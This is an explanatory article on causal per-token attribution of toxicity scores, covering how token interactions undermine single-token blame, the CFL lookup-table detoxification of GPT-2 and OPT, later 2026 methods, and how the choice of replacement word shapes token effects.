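# Per-token causal attribution of toxicity and other harmful attributes when tokens interact

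## What it means to blame one token for a toxic sentence

Causal token attribution methods measure how much a single token contributes to a harmful attribute of a text, such as toxicity, hatefulness or abuse. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes and generates. The methods use a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to recognise the attribute. Given a sentence s, the classifier returns an attribute score f(s) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that s has the attribute. A causal method replaces one token, runs the classifier again and records the change in the score.

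Researchers have studied toxicity more than any other attribute in this way. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably make its reader leave a discussion. Its classifier learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's talk pages that human raters had marked toxic or non-toxic. Google's Jigsaw unit, which produced the paper, also runs Perspective API, a free online service that returns a toxicity score for any short text.

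A classifier scores whole sentences, but several jobs, such as auditing, require knowing which words it reacts to. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. Outsiders cannot inspect how these services work internally, so their main way to test them is to change the text and see how the score changes.

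Developers of language models also want word scores. They filter toxic text out of their training data, and *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) counts 29 papers that used Perspective for this. Word scores could give such a filter a rule that takes little compute, or show which words lead it to remove text. *CFL* (Madhavan, Garg and colleagues, 2023) scores each token once, stores the results, and uses them during training to penalise a language model for harmful output. A person whose comment a platform has taken down may also want to know which word caused the removal.

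The auditor and the commenter want to know how the classifier behaves, while those who filter text or train a model care about harm and use the classifier as a stand-in for it.

### Co-occurrence and intervention

The easiest way to score a word is to calculate what share of the sentences containing it are toxic. This can mislead, as the word "Muslim" shows. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmark datasets, includes reader comments on online articles, which crowdworkers labeled for toxicity and for the groups mentioned. Of the 6,982 test comments that mention Muslims, 1,627 (23%) are toxic, compared with 1,260 of the 13,361 (9%) that mention Christians. The comments come from a larger set of 1.8 million, of which 8% are toxic (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*). By this measure, a mention of Muslims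 looks nearly three times as toxic as the average comment.

Those crowdworkers judged whether a comment mentioned a group, regardless of the wording. Counts of the word itself show a similar pattern. In the Wikipedia data of Dixon and colleagues, "muslim" appears in 0.20% of toxic comments and 0.10% of all comments, so a comment containing it was about twice as likely to be toxic as a random comment.

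"Muslim" is a spurious correlate, a word that often occurs in toxic sentences without making them toxic. People who attack Muslims tend to name them, but the abuse lies in the rest of what they write. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, gives nearly the same example. "Muslims" and "Islam" appear in comments that raters marked as Islamophobic, and models come to associate the words with toxicity. More careful labelling would not fix this. In a case that Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes for machine learning students, the labels on comments with identity terms were correct, but the model still learned to associate those terms with toxicity.

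*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) works through an older version of this problem from medicine. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded more often than a small puncture among patients with small stones (93% to 87%) and among patients with large stones (73% to 69%). Overall, though, surgery succeeded less often (78% to 83%), because doctors had used it mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. The overall rates mixed the effect of the treatment with the difficulty of the cases. In much the same way, counting toxic sentences mixes the effect of a word with the effect of the sentences it tends to appear in.

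The alternative is to intervene by changing the word while holding the rest of the sentence fixed, then measuring how the score changes. Dixon and colleagues filled templates such as "I am [identity]" and "I hate all [identity]" with one identity term after another, producing 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. If two sentences from the same template get different scores, the difference must come from the term, because nothing else changed.

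Madhavan and colleagues intervened on naturally occurring sentences and found that having "Muslim" in the sentence, rather than a substitute, raised scores by an average of 0.07 for abuse, 0.06 for hate and 0.04 for offence. These are changes in a score, measured on different data, so they can't be subtracted from the percentages above. Still, the word changes these classifiers' scores by only a few hundredths, although counts make it look like a strong marker of toxicity.

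Statisticians describe such an intervention in terms of potential outcomes. Each unit has two, Y(1) if it receives the treatment and Y(0) if it does not, and the effect of the treatment on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two ever happens. Someone who takes an aspirin and loses a headache never learns whether the headache would have gone away anyway. Researchers therefore usually compare averages over groups. In an experiment described in the textbook, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names.

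For token scores, the unit is a sentence, the treatment is the presence of the token, and the outcome is the attribute score. The usual trouble disappears, since a classifier will score both versions of the sentence. The token effect is then

f(s) − f(s′),

where s′ is the sentence s after one token has been replaced or removed. Averaging this over the sentences in a dataset that contain the token gives the average token effect, which the original papers call the ATE, for average treatment effect. (The textbook definition also presumes that a treatment has no hidden versions and that treating one unit leaves the others alone, conditions known together as SUTVA, the stable unit treatment value assumption.)

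### An effect on the classifier

Critics of the résumé experiment can object that changing a name changes the race an employer perceives, and that actual race may have a different effect. A similar objection applies to token effects, because replacing "Muslim" shows how the word changes the classifier's score, and a word can raise that score without harming anyone.

In slides that Jigsaw presented at a 2019 Data Council event, the sentence "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" received a toxicity score of 0.46. The sentence is a dictionary definition, so the identity words probably raised the score. The slides trace this sort of error to the training data, where frequently attacked groups are overrepresented in toxic comments. A spurious correlation in the data then becomes a real cause of the classifier's score, and an intervention will detect it. Intervening keeps a word's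 score from being confounded by the words it tends to appear with in the test sentences, but it can't remove associations the classifier learned in training. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that their scores rely on other people's classifiers, which tend to overestimate toxicity in texts that mention minority groups.

The bias is sizeable. In *WILDS*, the models trained with a correction for the scarcity of toxic comments still wrongly flagged about 19% of the harmless comments that mention Muslims, compared with 7% of those that mention Christians.

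The score also depends on who supplied the labels. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared three classifiers, each trained on labels from a different pool of raters: a control group, LGBTQ raters and African American raters. Both of the other models were better than the control model at ranking harmless comments containing "muslim" below toxic comments without the word. On "gay" and "queer", the model trained on African American raters' labels did worse than the control model. The token effects of these words would probably differ between the three models too, even on the same sentences.

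Even a single service's scores can change over time. Other researchers used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for testing language models. According to a 2026 critique by Hartmann and colleagues, around 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number counted as toxic by 49%. Jigsaw had retrained the model without a public changelog. A token effect measured with Perspective is therefore specific to one version of the service. It will also soon be impossible to recompute, since Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

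A more basic gap is that Perspective receives text without its speaker, target or surrounding conversation, all of which readers use to decide whether a remark is an insult. The critique cites a test on tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's agreement with human judgements of incivility reached an F1 of at most 0.33, where 1 is perfect. This isn't a problem for an auditor, who is studying the classifier's behaviour, including its mistakes. It is a problem for anyone studying harm, because a token effect describes harm to readers only as far as the classifier's score does.

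### When the harm lies in a combination

Suppose now that the classifier were a perfect judge of harm. One difficulty would remain, and it comes from the sentence.

A single number per token makes most sense if the score is a plain sum. In an additive model, a sentence's score is a constant plus one fixed contribution from each of its tokens:

f(s) = c + w(t₁) + w(t₂) + … + w(tₙ).

Replacing t₁ with another token u then lowers the score by w(t₁) − w(u), so in an additive model the token effect does not depend on the token's context, which is the rest of the sentence. One of the two sentence scores that Madhavan and colleagues use in training is additive in this way, since it sums the average token effects of the words in the sentence.

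Hateful language often depends on how words combine. In their audit of moderation services, Hartmann and colleagues quote a sentence asserting that a person's worth correlates with the amount of melanin in their skin. The sentence contains no slur and names no group. The words "melanin" and "worth" are inoffensive in other contexts, and the racism comes from the link between them.

A shorter example is "Your wife is a pig", where the two tokens of interest are "wife" and "pig". We replace "wife" with "pet" and "pig" with "delight". The scores below are invented for illustration.

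| Sentence | Tokens of interest present | f(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Your wife is a pig | both | 0.80 |
| Your wife is a delight | first only | 0.05 |
| Your pet is a pig | second only | 0.10 |
| Your pet is a delight | neither | 0.05 |

The interaction between the two tokens is

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither),

which here comes to 0.80 − 0.05 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.70. The formula is easier to grasp after regrouping. Next to "wife", the word "pig" raises the score by 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. Next to "pet" it raises the score by 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. The interaction is the gap between these two effects. In an additive model the gap would be zero for every pair of tokens. It can also be negative: if one insult has already pushed the score close to 1, a second has little room to add anything.

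Replacing "pig" in the toxic sentence lowers the score by 0.75, and replacing "wife" lowers it by 0.70. These effects add up to 1.45, but replacing both words lowers the score by only 0.75. Each effect includes the whole interaction between the two words, so adding them counts it twice. Each number correctly measures the effect of changing one word and leaving the other alone, but the two numbers aren't shares of the total blame.

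Averaging over many sentences hides the problem without removing it. If nine out of ten sentences with "pig" in a dataset resemble the one about the pet and the tenth resembles the insult, the average token effect of "pig" is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.12. If the proportions are reversed, the average is 0.68, even though the classifier and the word are the same. No sentence in either dataset has a token effect of 0.12 or 0.68. A filter that relied on the first average would probably let the insult through, and one that relied on the second might delete a remark about somebody's pet.

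We can always compute a token's average effect, whether or not the tokens interact. But it is much less clear what we can infer from that average about the next sentence, where the token may have different neighbours.

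## Computing a token's average effect

To compute an average token effect, one first has to decide what goes into the sentence in place of the token. Madhavan and colleagues leave that choice to a masked language model, a model such as BERT that learned to guess hidden words from the words around them. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Hide the token in a sentence that contains it.
2. Have the masked language model propose substitutes that fit the gap.
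3. Run the classifier on the original sentence and on each altered one, and subtract the average score of the altered sentences from the score of the original.
4. Do this for every sentence in the dataset that contains the token, and average the results.

The worked example applies the first three steps to one sentence, "Gender1 people are stupid", where "Gender1" stands for the name of a group. Perspective API scores the sentence 0.92.

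| Hidden token | Altered sentences | Average score | Token effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender1 | "Gender2 people are stupid" (0.90), "Many people are stupid" (0.86) | 0.88 | 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04 |
| stupid | "Gender1 people are smart" (0.04), "Gender1 people are beautiful" (0.06) | 0.05 | 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87 |

The insult gets nearly all of the blame and the group name very little, which is the result one would hope for. (The example never replaces both words at once, so it can't show whether they interact.)

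Write s[t→u] for the sentence s with the substitute u in place of the token t. The token effect in one sentence is then

TE(s, t) = f(s) − E_u[ f(s[t→u]) ],

where E_u is the average over the substitutes. The example gives its two substitutes equal weight, while the formula uses the probabilities that the masked model assigns to possible substitutes. Averaging again, over the sentences in the dataset D that contain t, gives the average token effect:

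ATE(t) = E_{s in D, t in s}[ TE(s, t) ].

Madhavan and colleagues computed tokens' average effects for three attributes, using versions of HateBERT (a BERT model retrained to detect abusive language) that other researchers had tuned to recognise offensive, abusive and hateful text. The sentences came from two public datasets of toxic and offensive posts. The computation took 45 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, and most scores changed little when they switched to another masking model. They stored the results in one lookup table per attribute.

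The paper prints a small extract from these tables, with scores for six words that name groups of people. Eight of the 18 scores are negative. "Hispanic", for instance, has average effects of −0.08 for abuse, −0.07 for hate and −0.06 for offence. A negative effect means that the classifier scored the altered sentences higher, on average, than the originals. This could happen if the masked model sometimes filled the gap with a ruder word, or with the name of a group that the classifier scores higher.

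### Scoring a sentence from the table

The average effects come from real interventions, since the classifier scored each altered sentence. To score a new sentence, Madhavan and colleagues look up the average effect of each of its tokens and combine them without running the classifier, so no intervention supports the combined score.

They present the rule for combining them as a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that state how each variable arises from its causes. The variable here is a running score A_t, which covers the first t tokens of the sentence. When the next token x_t arrives, the score changes in one of two ways:

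A_t = A_{t−1} + ATE(x_t), or A_t = max(A_{t−1}, ATE(x_t)).

At the end of the sentence, the first rule gives the sum of the average token effects, and the second gives the largest. Both are meant as special cases of an Lp norm, which raises the absolute value of each number to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. As p grows, the largest number counts for more.

The method's strongest assumption is that the entries in the table can be combined into a score for a whole sentence. Each entry describes what happens when one token changes and its neighbours stay fixed, and these measurements don't show that combining them is valid. None of the rules has a term for a combination of tokens. For example, the table has entries for "wife" and "pig" but none for the two together.

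In the invented scores for "Your wife is a pig", replacing "pet" with "wife" raised the score by 0.70 when the sentence ended in "pig" but did not change it when the sentence ended in "delight". Under the sum rule, the swap changes the score by ATE(wife) − ATE(pet) in both sentences, so no choice of table entries can produce both results.

The maximum is a little more flexible because it captures a crude form of redundancy. If a sentence already contains a severe insult, adding a milder one doesn't change the score. But a sentence can never score higher than its worst word, so one made entirely of inoffensive words, such as the sentence linking melanin to a person's worth, will get a low score regardless of its meaning.

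The sum is meaningful if the classifier is additive, because it then roughly equals the difference between the sentence's score and its score with every token replaced by a typical substitute. The maximum has no comparable justification, though it may be a reasonable rule of thumb where one bad word is enough to make a sentence toxic.

Negative effects cause a further problem. Madhavan and colleagues describe the sum as the L1 norm and the maximum as the L∞ norm. Norms use absolute values, so these descriptions hold only if no effect is negative. Take a sentence containing "Muslim" (0.07 for abuse) and "Hispanic" (−0.08), and ignore its other words:

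| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | −0.01 |
| L1 norm | 0.15 |
| Plain maximum | 0.07 |
| L∞ norm | 0.08 |

The choice matters when the score is used as a training penalty. With a plain sum, a language model can reduce its penalty by adding words that have negative effects. A plain sum also penalises longer sentences more if most effects are positive. An L1 norm penalises the model for using "Hispanic" just as it would for using a mild insult. The paper's equations show the plain sum and maximum, but its training settings list the norms, so anyone wanting to reproduce the work would have to check the code.

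In a follow-up, *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, two members of the team, Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023), kept the formula for tokens but dropped the sum and scored sentences by the maximum alone, while allowing for other Lp norms in principle. They ignore words missing from the table, which they acknowledge could hurt if such a word mattered. They also argue that, under two assumptions, the average effect of a spurious correlate can't exceed 0.25.

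Madhavan and Wadhawan compared average token effects with the predictions of the classifiers behind them, for seven classifiers and the words "African", "Black", "female" and "gay". The effect was lower than the prediction in 20 of the 28 cases. For "gay", a logistic regression model predicted 0.470, and the average effect was 0.167. They take this as evidence that the method reduces bias, but the evidence is weak. A token effect is the difference between two scores, and subtracting the score of the altered sentence tends to produce a smaller number even if the classifier is badly biased.

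### Fine-tuning GPT-2 and OPT

Madhavan and colleagues penalise a language model using these tables rather than the classifier's own score for the model's output, for two main reasons. The classifier's score would penalise harmless mentions of groups such as Muslims. The classifier is also itself a language model, so running it on every piece of text during training is slow, whereas looking up numbers in a table takes almost no time.

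They fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and OPT with 350 million. The prompts came from about 20,000 toxic sentences in the two datasets that had supplied the token scores. They used only toxic prompts because a model learns from this penalty only when it generates toxic text, which it seldom does after a harmless prompt. For each prompt, the model generated about 25 completions. They scored each completion with the lookup tables and trained the model to lower those scores. To keep the model fluent, they proposed alternating this with ordinary language training on non-toxic text. They fine-tuned each base model once with the sum and once with the maximum, producing four models.

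The evaluation used the roughly 100,000 prompts of *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). Each model completed every prompt 25 times, and Perspective API scored the completions. The main measure, also from that paper, is the share of prompts with at least one completion scoring above 0.5.

| Model | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original | 0.179 | 0.978 |
| GPT-2, trained with maximum | 0.111 | 0.967 |
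| GPT-2, trained with sum | 0.108 | 0.968 |
| OPT, original | 0.237 | 0.966 |
| OPT, trained with maximum | 0.120 | 0.966 |
| OPT, trained with sum | 0.136 | 0.964 |

On non-toxic prompts, the training cut OPT's chance of at least one toxic completion by about half (from 0.237 to 0.120 with the maximum) and GPT-2's by about 40%. It had almost no effect on toxic prompts.

This is partly because Perspective scored the prompt together with the continuation, so a toxic prompt made a toxic score nearly certain whatever the model wrote next. The paper also reports scores for the continuation alone, and these still show the method helping much less on toxic prompts. The OPT model trained with the maximum improved from 0.770 to 0.717 on toxic prompts and from 0.327 to 0.199 on non-toxic ones. The GPT-2 model trained with the sum improved from 0.269 to 0.191 on non-toxic prompts but got slightly worse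 on toxic ones, going from 0.749 to 0.757.

More training steps reduced toxicity but made the models less fluent, raising their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The team picked settings that balanced the two. They also checked whether the models had become worse at handling sentences about protected groups, a known side effect of detoxification. The models did get worse, but less so than comparable models from earlier work.

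### Why this doesn't test additivity

The sum and the maximum reflect quite different assumptions about how words make a sentence toxic, yet they performed almost alike. The maximum was ahead by 0.016 on OPT and the sum by 0.003 on GPT-2. Both rules use the same table, and under either one the easiest way for a model to lower its penalty is to stop using the few words with very high scores. A model that learns to avoid those words will do better on this benchmark even if the table is useless for judging whole sentences, so the similar results don't show that the way words combine is unimportant.

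A proper test of whether ignoring combinations matters would need another version of each model, trained on the full classifier's score with the same prompts and number of steps. If that version did no better, one could say that ignoring combinations did little harm, at least for this purpose. Madhavan and colleagues didn't train such a version, or one that used a table of co-occurrence scores. Without the second comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the causal calculation. Any list that gave high scores to common insults might have worked about as well.

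Their comparison with other detoxification methods doesn't fill the gap. The figures for those methods match the ones published in *RealToxicityPrompts* three years earlier, and the CFL paper notes that they come from different subsets of the prompts. Even for the same model, the original GPT-2, the chance of at least one toxic completion on non-toxic prompts was 0.48 in *RealToxicityPrompts* and 0.179 in the CFL paper. That difference is larger than any improvement Madhavan and colleagues report.

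PPLM, a method that uses a classifier to steer a model as it generates text, illustrates the risk. Its figure fell by about two thirds, from 0.48 to 0.17, while CFL's fell by about 40%, from 0.179 to 0.108. PPLM therefore had the larger reduction despite its higher final figure. Even these percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the prompts and the scored text differed.

The version of Perspective may also have differed. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the published output of several detoxified models in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). For one method, released only months earlier, the average score of each prompt's most toxic completion fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same text. They advise researchers to rescore old output rather than copy old scores, and to treat comparisons as unsafe when the output is unavailable.

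The 2020 results allow a more useful comparison because the methods shared one baseline. Two of them worked token by token. A blocklist of swear words and slurs lowered GPT-2's figure on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.43, and a learned toxicity weight for each token lowered it to 0.39. Further training on non-toxic documents lowered it to 0.23, and PPLM, which the team tested on only a tenth of the prompts because it was slow, reached 0.17. Scores for single tokens seem to have missed much of what the other methods caught, but the methods differ in many ways besides how they treat combinations, so this is only suggestive.

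All of these results come from older models. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and OPT from 2022, and both are tiny by current standards. Researchers still score tokens one at a time.

### Scoring single tokens in 2026

Singh, Xu and colleagues (February 2026) used a simpler version of the same intervention in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*. They collected continuations that language models had written for 2,000 toxic prompts, then masked or removed each token in turn and reran a toxicity classifier. If the score fell by at least 0.5, they labelled the token toxic. They did not average over sentences or build a lookup table, so each label applies only to the sentence it came from.

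This method avoids applying token averages to new sentences, but it still labels one token at a time. If masking lowered the invented score of "Your wife is a pig" as much as replacement did, both words would pass the threshold, and "wife" would count as a toxic token. Singh and colleagues write that toxic meaning is often contextual and compositional, and they criticise earlier work for relying on signals from single tokens. They therefore score the complete continuation each time. This accounts for context but doesn't separate a token's own contribution from what it adds in combination with other tokens.

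They used the labels to find directions in a model's internal activity that make toxic tokens more likely, then weakened those directions while the model was writing. In Mistral-7B, toxicity fell from 50.4% to 31.4%, while perplexity worsened from 7.7 to 9.2. In GPT-2 Medium, toxicity hardly changed. Moving the threshold anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8 changed toxicity by at most 0.3 percentage points. Users therefore don't need to choose the threshold carefully within that range, but the final toxicity is also weak evidence of whether the labels were right.

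A more cautious design, *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October. It repairs a language model by editing its weights at the point where its output turns toxic. It scores the text after each new token until the score passes a threshold. It then removes each of the last five tokens in turn and selects the one whose removal lowers the score most. Next, it tries up to 30 alternatives in that position, sorts them into toxic and acceptable ones, and edits the model to favour an acceptable one. Finally, the model rewrites the whole continuation, and *FORGE* undoes the edit if the sentence's toxicity has risen by more than a small tolerance.

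Hsu and colleagues note that toxicity often depends on the meaning of the preceding text and not on one isolated token. Their system allows for this by using token effects only to choose where to intervene, and the classifier's score for the full sentence to decide whether to keep the change. If the system picks the wrong token, it probably just wastes an attempt. In CFL the token scores were the only training signal for toxicity, so nothing during training would have caught such a mistake. Across five models, Hsu and colleagues' repairs reduced average toxicity by 70.5% to 93.7%.

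*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) still relies on counting. It ranks tokens by log-odds, which measure how much more often a token appears in one class of text than in the rest, and uses the scores to steer generation. This ranking has the same weakness as any co-occurrence score. *CausalDetox* (2026) extends the causal approach from tokens to attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, and ranks them by a causal score. Switching off the top 36 heads in LLaMA-3-8B lowered toxicity by 16.4%. Choosing heads whose activity predicted toxicity instead gave erratic results, and switching off the top 12 raised toxicity by 3.1%.

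Other researchers use gradients and replace no words at all. *MUTEX* (2026), a system that highlights toxic passages in Urdu, relies on integrated gradients. A model represents each token as a list of numbers. The method starts from a blank baseline x′, such as all zeros, moves gradually to the real input x, and adds up how strongly the score F responds to each token along the way:

Attribution(xᵢ) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

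The attributions of all the tokens add up to F(x) − F(x′), so they don't count an interaction twice, as replacing each token separately does. However, most points between the baseline and the input don't correspond to any actual sentence, so the model's outputs at those points may be a poor guide to its behavior on real text.

In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (January 2026), Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu applied a variant of this method to seven language models to find which words in a prompt lead to toxic output. They kept prompts whose output scored at least 0.8 on Perspective, computed an attribution for each token, and clustered the tokens into a high-attribution group and a low-attribution group. Nouns were the largest category in the high-attribution group, at 25% of the prompt tokens. From this they conclude that nouns, especially those naming particular people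 or groups, are strong triggers of toxic output.

That claim is stronger than the evidence supports. Nouns are common in any English text, so a 25% share means little unless we know what share of all the words in the prompts are nouns. Some individual attributions are also hard to believe. For one obscene prompt, the method put "go" and "a" in the high group and both sexual words in the low group.

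## Choosing what replaces the token

A token effect is the difference between the score of the original text and its score after the token is replaced, so it depends on the replacement. In "Your wife is a pig", the effect of "pig" is large if "delight" replaces it, close to zero if "cow" does, and hard to predict if the token is simply deleted. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method for dividing a prediction among its inputs needs a reference point of this kind, and that researchers should report theirs. If a paper gives the effect of "removing" a word without saying what replaced it, the treatment has hidden versions, which SUTVA rules out.

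### Leaving a hole

Deletion tests how the classifier would score the sentence without the word. This works well for "stupid" in "you stupid idiot", because "you idiot" is ordinary English. It works less well when the remaining text is ungrammatical, because the broken grammar, rather than the missing word, may change the score.

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a sentiment classifier that treats all ungrammatical text as negative. It rates "It's a masterpiece." as positive and "It's a ." as negative. Deleting a word from a positive review would often cause a large drop in the positive score, whether or not the word expressed an opinion, while deleting one from a negative review would change nothing.

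A mask symbol is a special token that stands for a hidden word. Substituting it for a word tests how the classifier scores a sentence that shows where the word is but not which word it is. However, the classifier's training texts usually contained no such symbol, and other meaningless fillers have the same problem. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) replaced a comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" with a padding symbol. A sentiment classifier's score fell from 0.979 to 0.890, so by this measure the comma has an effect of about 0.09.

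Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain where such numbers come from in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose a classifier learns from a dictionary to rate single words as positive or negative. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a lone mask symbol, so each word's effect is its own score minus the mask symbol's score. The mask symbol's score depends on the random starting weights and the training settings, not on the training data, so two classifiers that agree on every real word could still give different token effects.

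Deleting a single token seems to do only modest damage on average. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that deleting one word lowered the accuracy of BERT classifiers by 1 to 5 percentage points on three tasks, while deleting about half the words lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Deletion is therefore a bigger concern for methods that remove several tokens at once, as tests for interactions must. A small average loss of accuracy can also hide large changes in the scores of particular sentences.

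Two remedies leave the token's place empty and change how the classifier responds to the gap. Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on extra copies of the texts with random tokens removed, which raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on ordinary texts by 0.7 points. The resulting token effects describe the retrained classifier, so they don't help someone auditing a commercial service. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the classifier unchanged and fit a simple linear correction to its outputs on texts with missing tokens. An auditor could try this on any service that returns a score and not just a verdict. They tested it on medical tasks, so we don't know how well it would work for toxicity.

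### Putting in a chosen word

Replacing the token with a fixed neutral word, such as "person" for every noun, measures how much more toxic the sentence is with the original word than with the neutral one. Using the same replacement in every sentence makes the effects easier to compare. But no word fits everywhere, and a poor fit brings back the problem of unnatural text. It is also unclear what counts as neutral for some words. The effect of "Muslim" relative to "Christian" may differ from its effect relative to "tall", and an auditor might reasonably want either.

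Replacing a token with a synonym tests whether the wording matters when the meaning stays roughly the same. This is a poor way to measure the harm an insult does, because a close synonym of an insult is usually another insult. It is better suited to measuring how sensitive a model's answers are to small changes in the prompt, as Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) do in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*. They replace each token in a prompt with its nearest neighbours, the tokens that a model represents most similarly, and measure how much the answers change. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they sample many answers to both versions and compare the two sets. This could reveal, for example, that a model's legal advice depends on the client's name. But it can miss a word's large effect on harm if the word's neighbours have the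 same effect.

*Which Words Matter Most in Zero-Shot Prompts?* (2025) replaces each word with synonyms or other members of the same category, and also removes it, for about nine altered prompts per word. It treats a shift in performance after any meaningful alteration as a sign that the word matters. This is a reasonable way to find influential words, but the score mixes the effects of different kinds of alteration, which answer different questions.

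### Sampling a word that fits

In 2020 two teams addressed the problem of unnatural text by averaging over substitutes from a masked language model, as Madhavan and colleagues later did in CFL. Harbecke and Alt call this occlusion with a language model, and their formula for the token effect is the same as CFL's. Kim and colleagues call their version input marginalisation. They subtract log-odds, log₂(f/(1 − f)), instead of the scores themselves, so score changes near 0 and 1 get more weight.

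BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so averaging over every possible substitute takes a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues ignored substitutes with a probability below 0.001, which left an average of 33 per token. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the full calculation.

Sampling reduced the scores of words that shouldn't matter. In movie reviews, words that human raters had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average, compared with 0.175 when a padding symbol replaced them.

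Sampling replacements can also find effects that deletion misses. Harbecke and Alt give the example of a review that reads "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Of the methods they compared, only those that sampled replacements gave "forced" much weight. The classifier still classified the review as negative when "cold" or "old" replaced "forced", but switched to positive with "warm" or "beautiful". Across whole datasets, the scores from sampling and deletion had an average correlation of 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and only 0.25 for grammaticality. The two methods evidently measure different things. Sampling measures how the sentence compares with what people usually write in that position.

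### When the context suggests another insult

That question has an awkward answer when people usually write something abusive in the token's position. Suppose a classifier gives "You are such an idiot" and "My neighbour is an idiot" a score of 0.90 each if the last word is an insult and 0.05 if it isn't. The fixed neutral replacement is "optimist". The numbers are invented.

| | "You are such an idiot" | "My neighbour is an idiot" |
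|---|---|---|
| Sampled substitutes | idiot (50%), imbecile (30%), angel (20%) | artist (60%), engineer (40%) |
| Average score with sampled substitutes | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Token effect, sampled substitutes | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Token effect, "optimist" | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The fixed replacement shows that the classifier treats "idiot" identically in the two sentences. Sampling makes the word look five times as harmful in the second sentence as in the first, because the phrase "You are such an" leads the masked model to suggest more insults. The context therefore affects the measurement through both the classifier and the choice of substitutes. Sampled token effects will vary from sentence to sentence even if the classifier is perfectly additive, so this variation alone is not evidence of an interaction.

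Part of the problem is that the masked model can suggest the original word. If it gives that word a probability of p, then

TE(s, t) = (1 − p) × [f(s) − average score with the other substitutes].

The classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, so a word's measured effect cannot exceed 1 − p, where p is the probability the replacement model gives the original word, however strongly the classifier reacts to it. Pham and colleagues found that BERT's top guess was the hidden word between 49% and 65% of the time, depending on the dataset. In those cases it gave the word an average probability of at least 0.81, which limits a typical effect to about 0.19. In "hot air balloons", BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The word's attribution stayed near zero even after they randomised some of the classifier's weights, so it contained almost no information about the classifier.

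Excluding the original word from the substitutes raises the first effect in the example from 0.17 to 0.34. That is still well below 0.85, because "imbecile" remains among them. Pham and colleagues add that when a word is almost certain, the alternatives are so improbable that the text becomes unnatural again. In CFL, Madhavan and colleagues describe the substitutes as alternatives to the original token, but their formula averages over the whole vocabulary. Anyone repeating the calculation should say whether the substitutes included the original word.

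Another option is to draw substitutes by their overall frequency, ignoring the context. This keeps the context from making insults likely substitutes, but most of the resulting sentences are nonsense. Kim and colleagues tried it and judged the scores misleading.

The problem also affects audits of identity terms. In a comment attacking Muslims, a masked model may well replace "Muslim" with the name of another group that people often attack. If the classifier overreacts to both names, the overreactions cancel out. The small average effects that Madhavan and colleagues report for "Muslim" could mean that the classifiers don't overreact to the word, or that they overreact about equally to the names of several groups.

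The evidence that sampling beats deletion is weak. Kim and colleagues tested their scores by replacing the highest-scoring words with BERT's suggestions and measuring how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. Pham and colleagues showed that this test favours sampling because it uses the same kind of replacement. When the test deleted the words instead, deletion scored better. They also retrained classifiers on texts without the highest-scoring words, which avoids some of this bias, and found no advantage for sampling.

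### Changing the masking model in CFL

Madhavan and colleagues checked whether their scores depend on which model supplies the substitutes. They computed the average token effects with both RoBERTa and BERT as the masking model, and the effect differed by more than 0.2 for only 2% of tokens. They take this as a sign of robustness.

But 0.2 is a generous margin. The 18 published scores for group names all lie between -0.11 and 0.11, so a shift of 0.15 could reverse the sign of any of them without counting as a large change. It also matters which tokens make up the 2%, because most words are harmless and probably have effects near zero whichever model fills the gap. In a table of 10,000 tokens, 2% is 200 tokens, which could include most of the strong insults or none of them. The paper's histogram groups tokens by the size of the change without identifying them.

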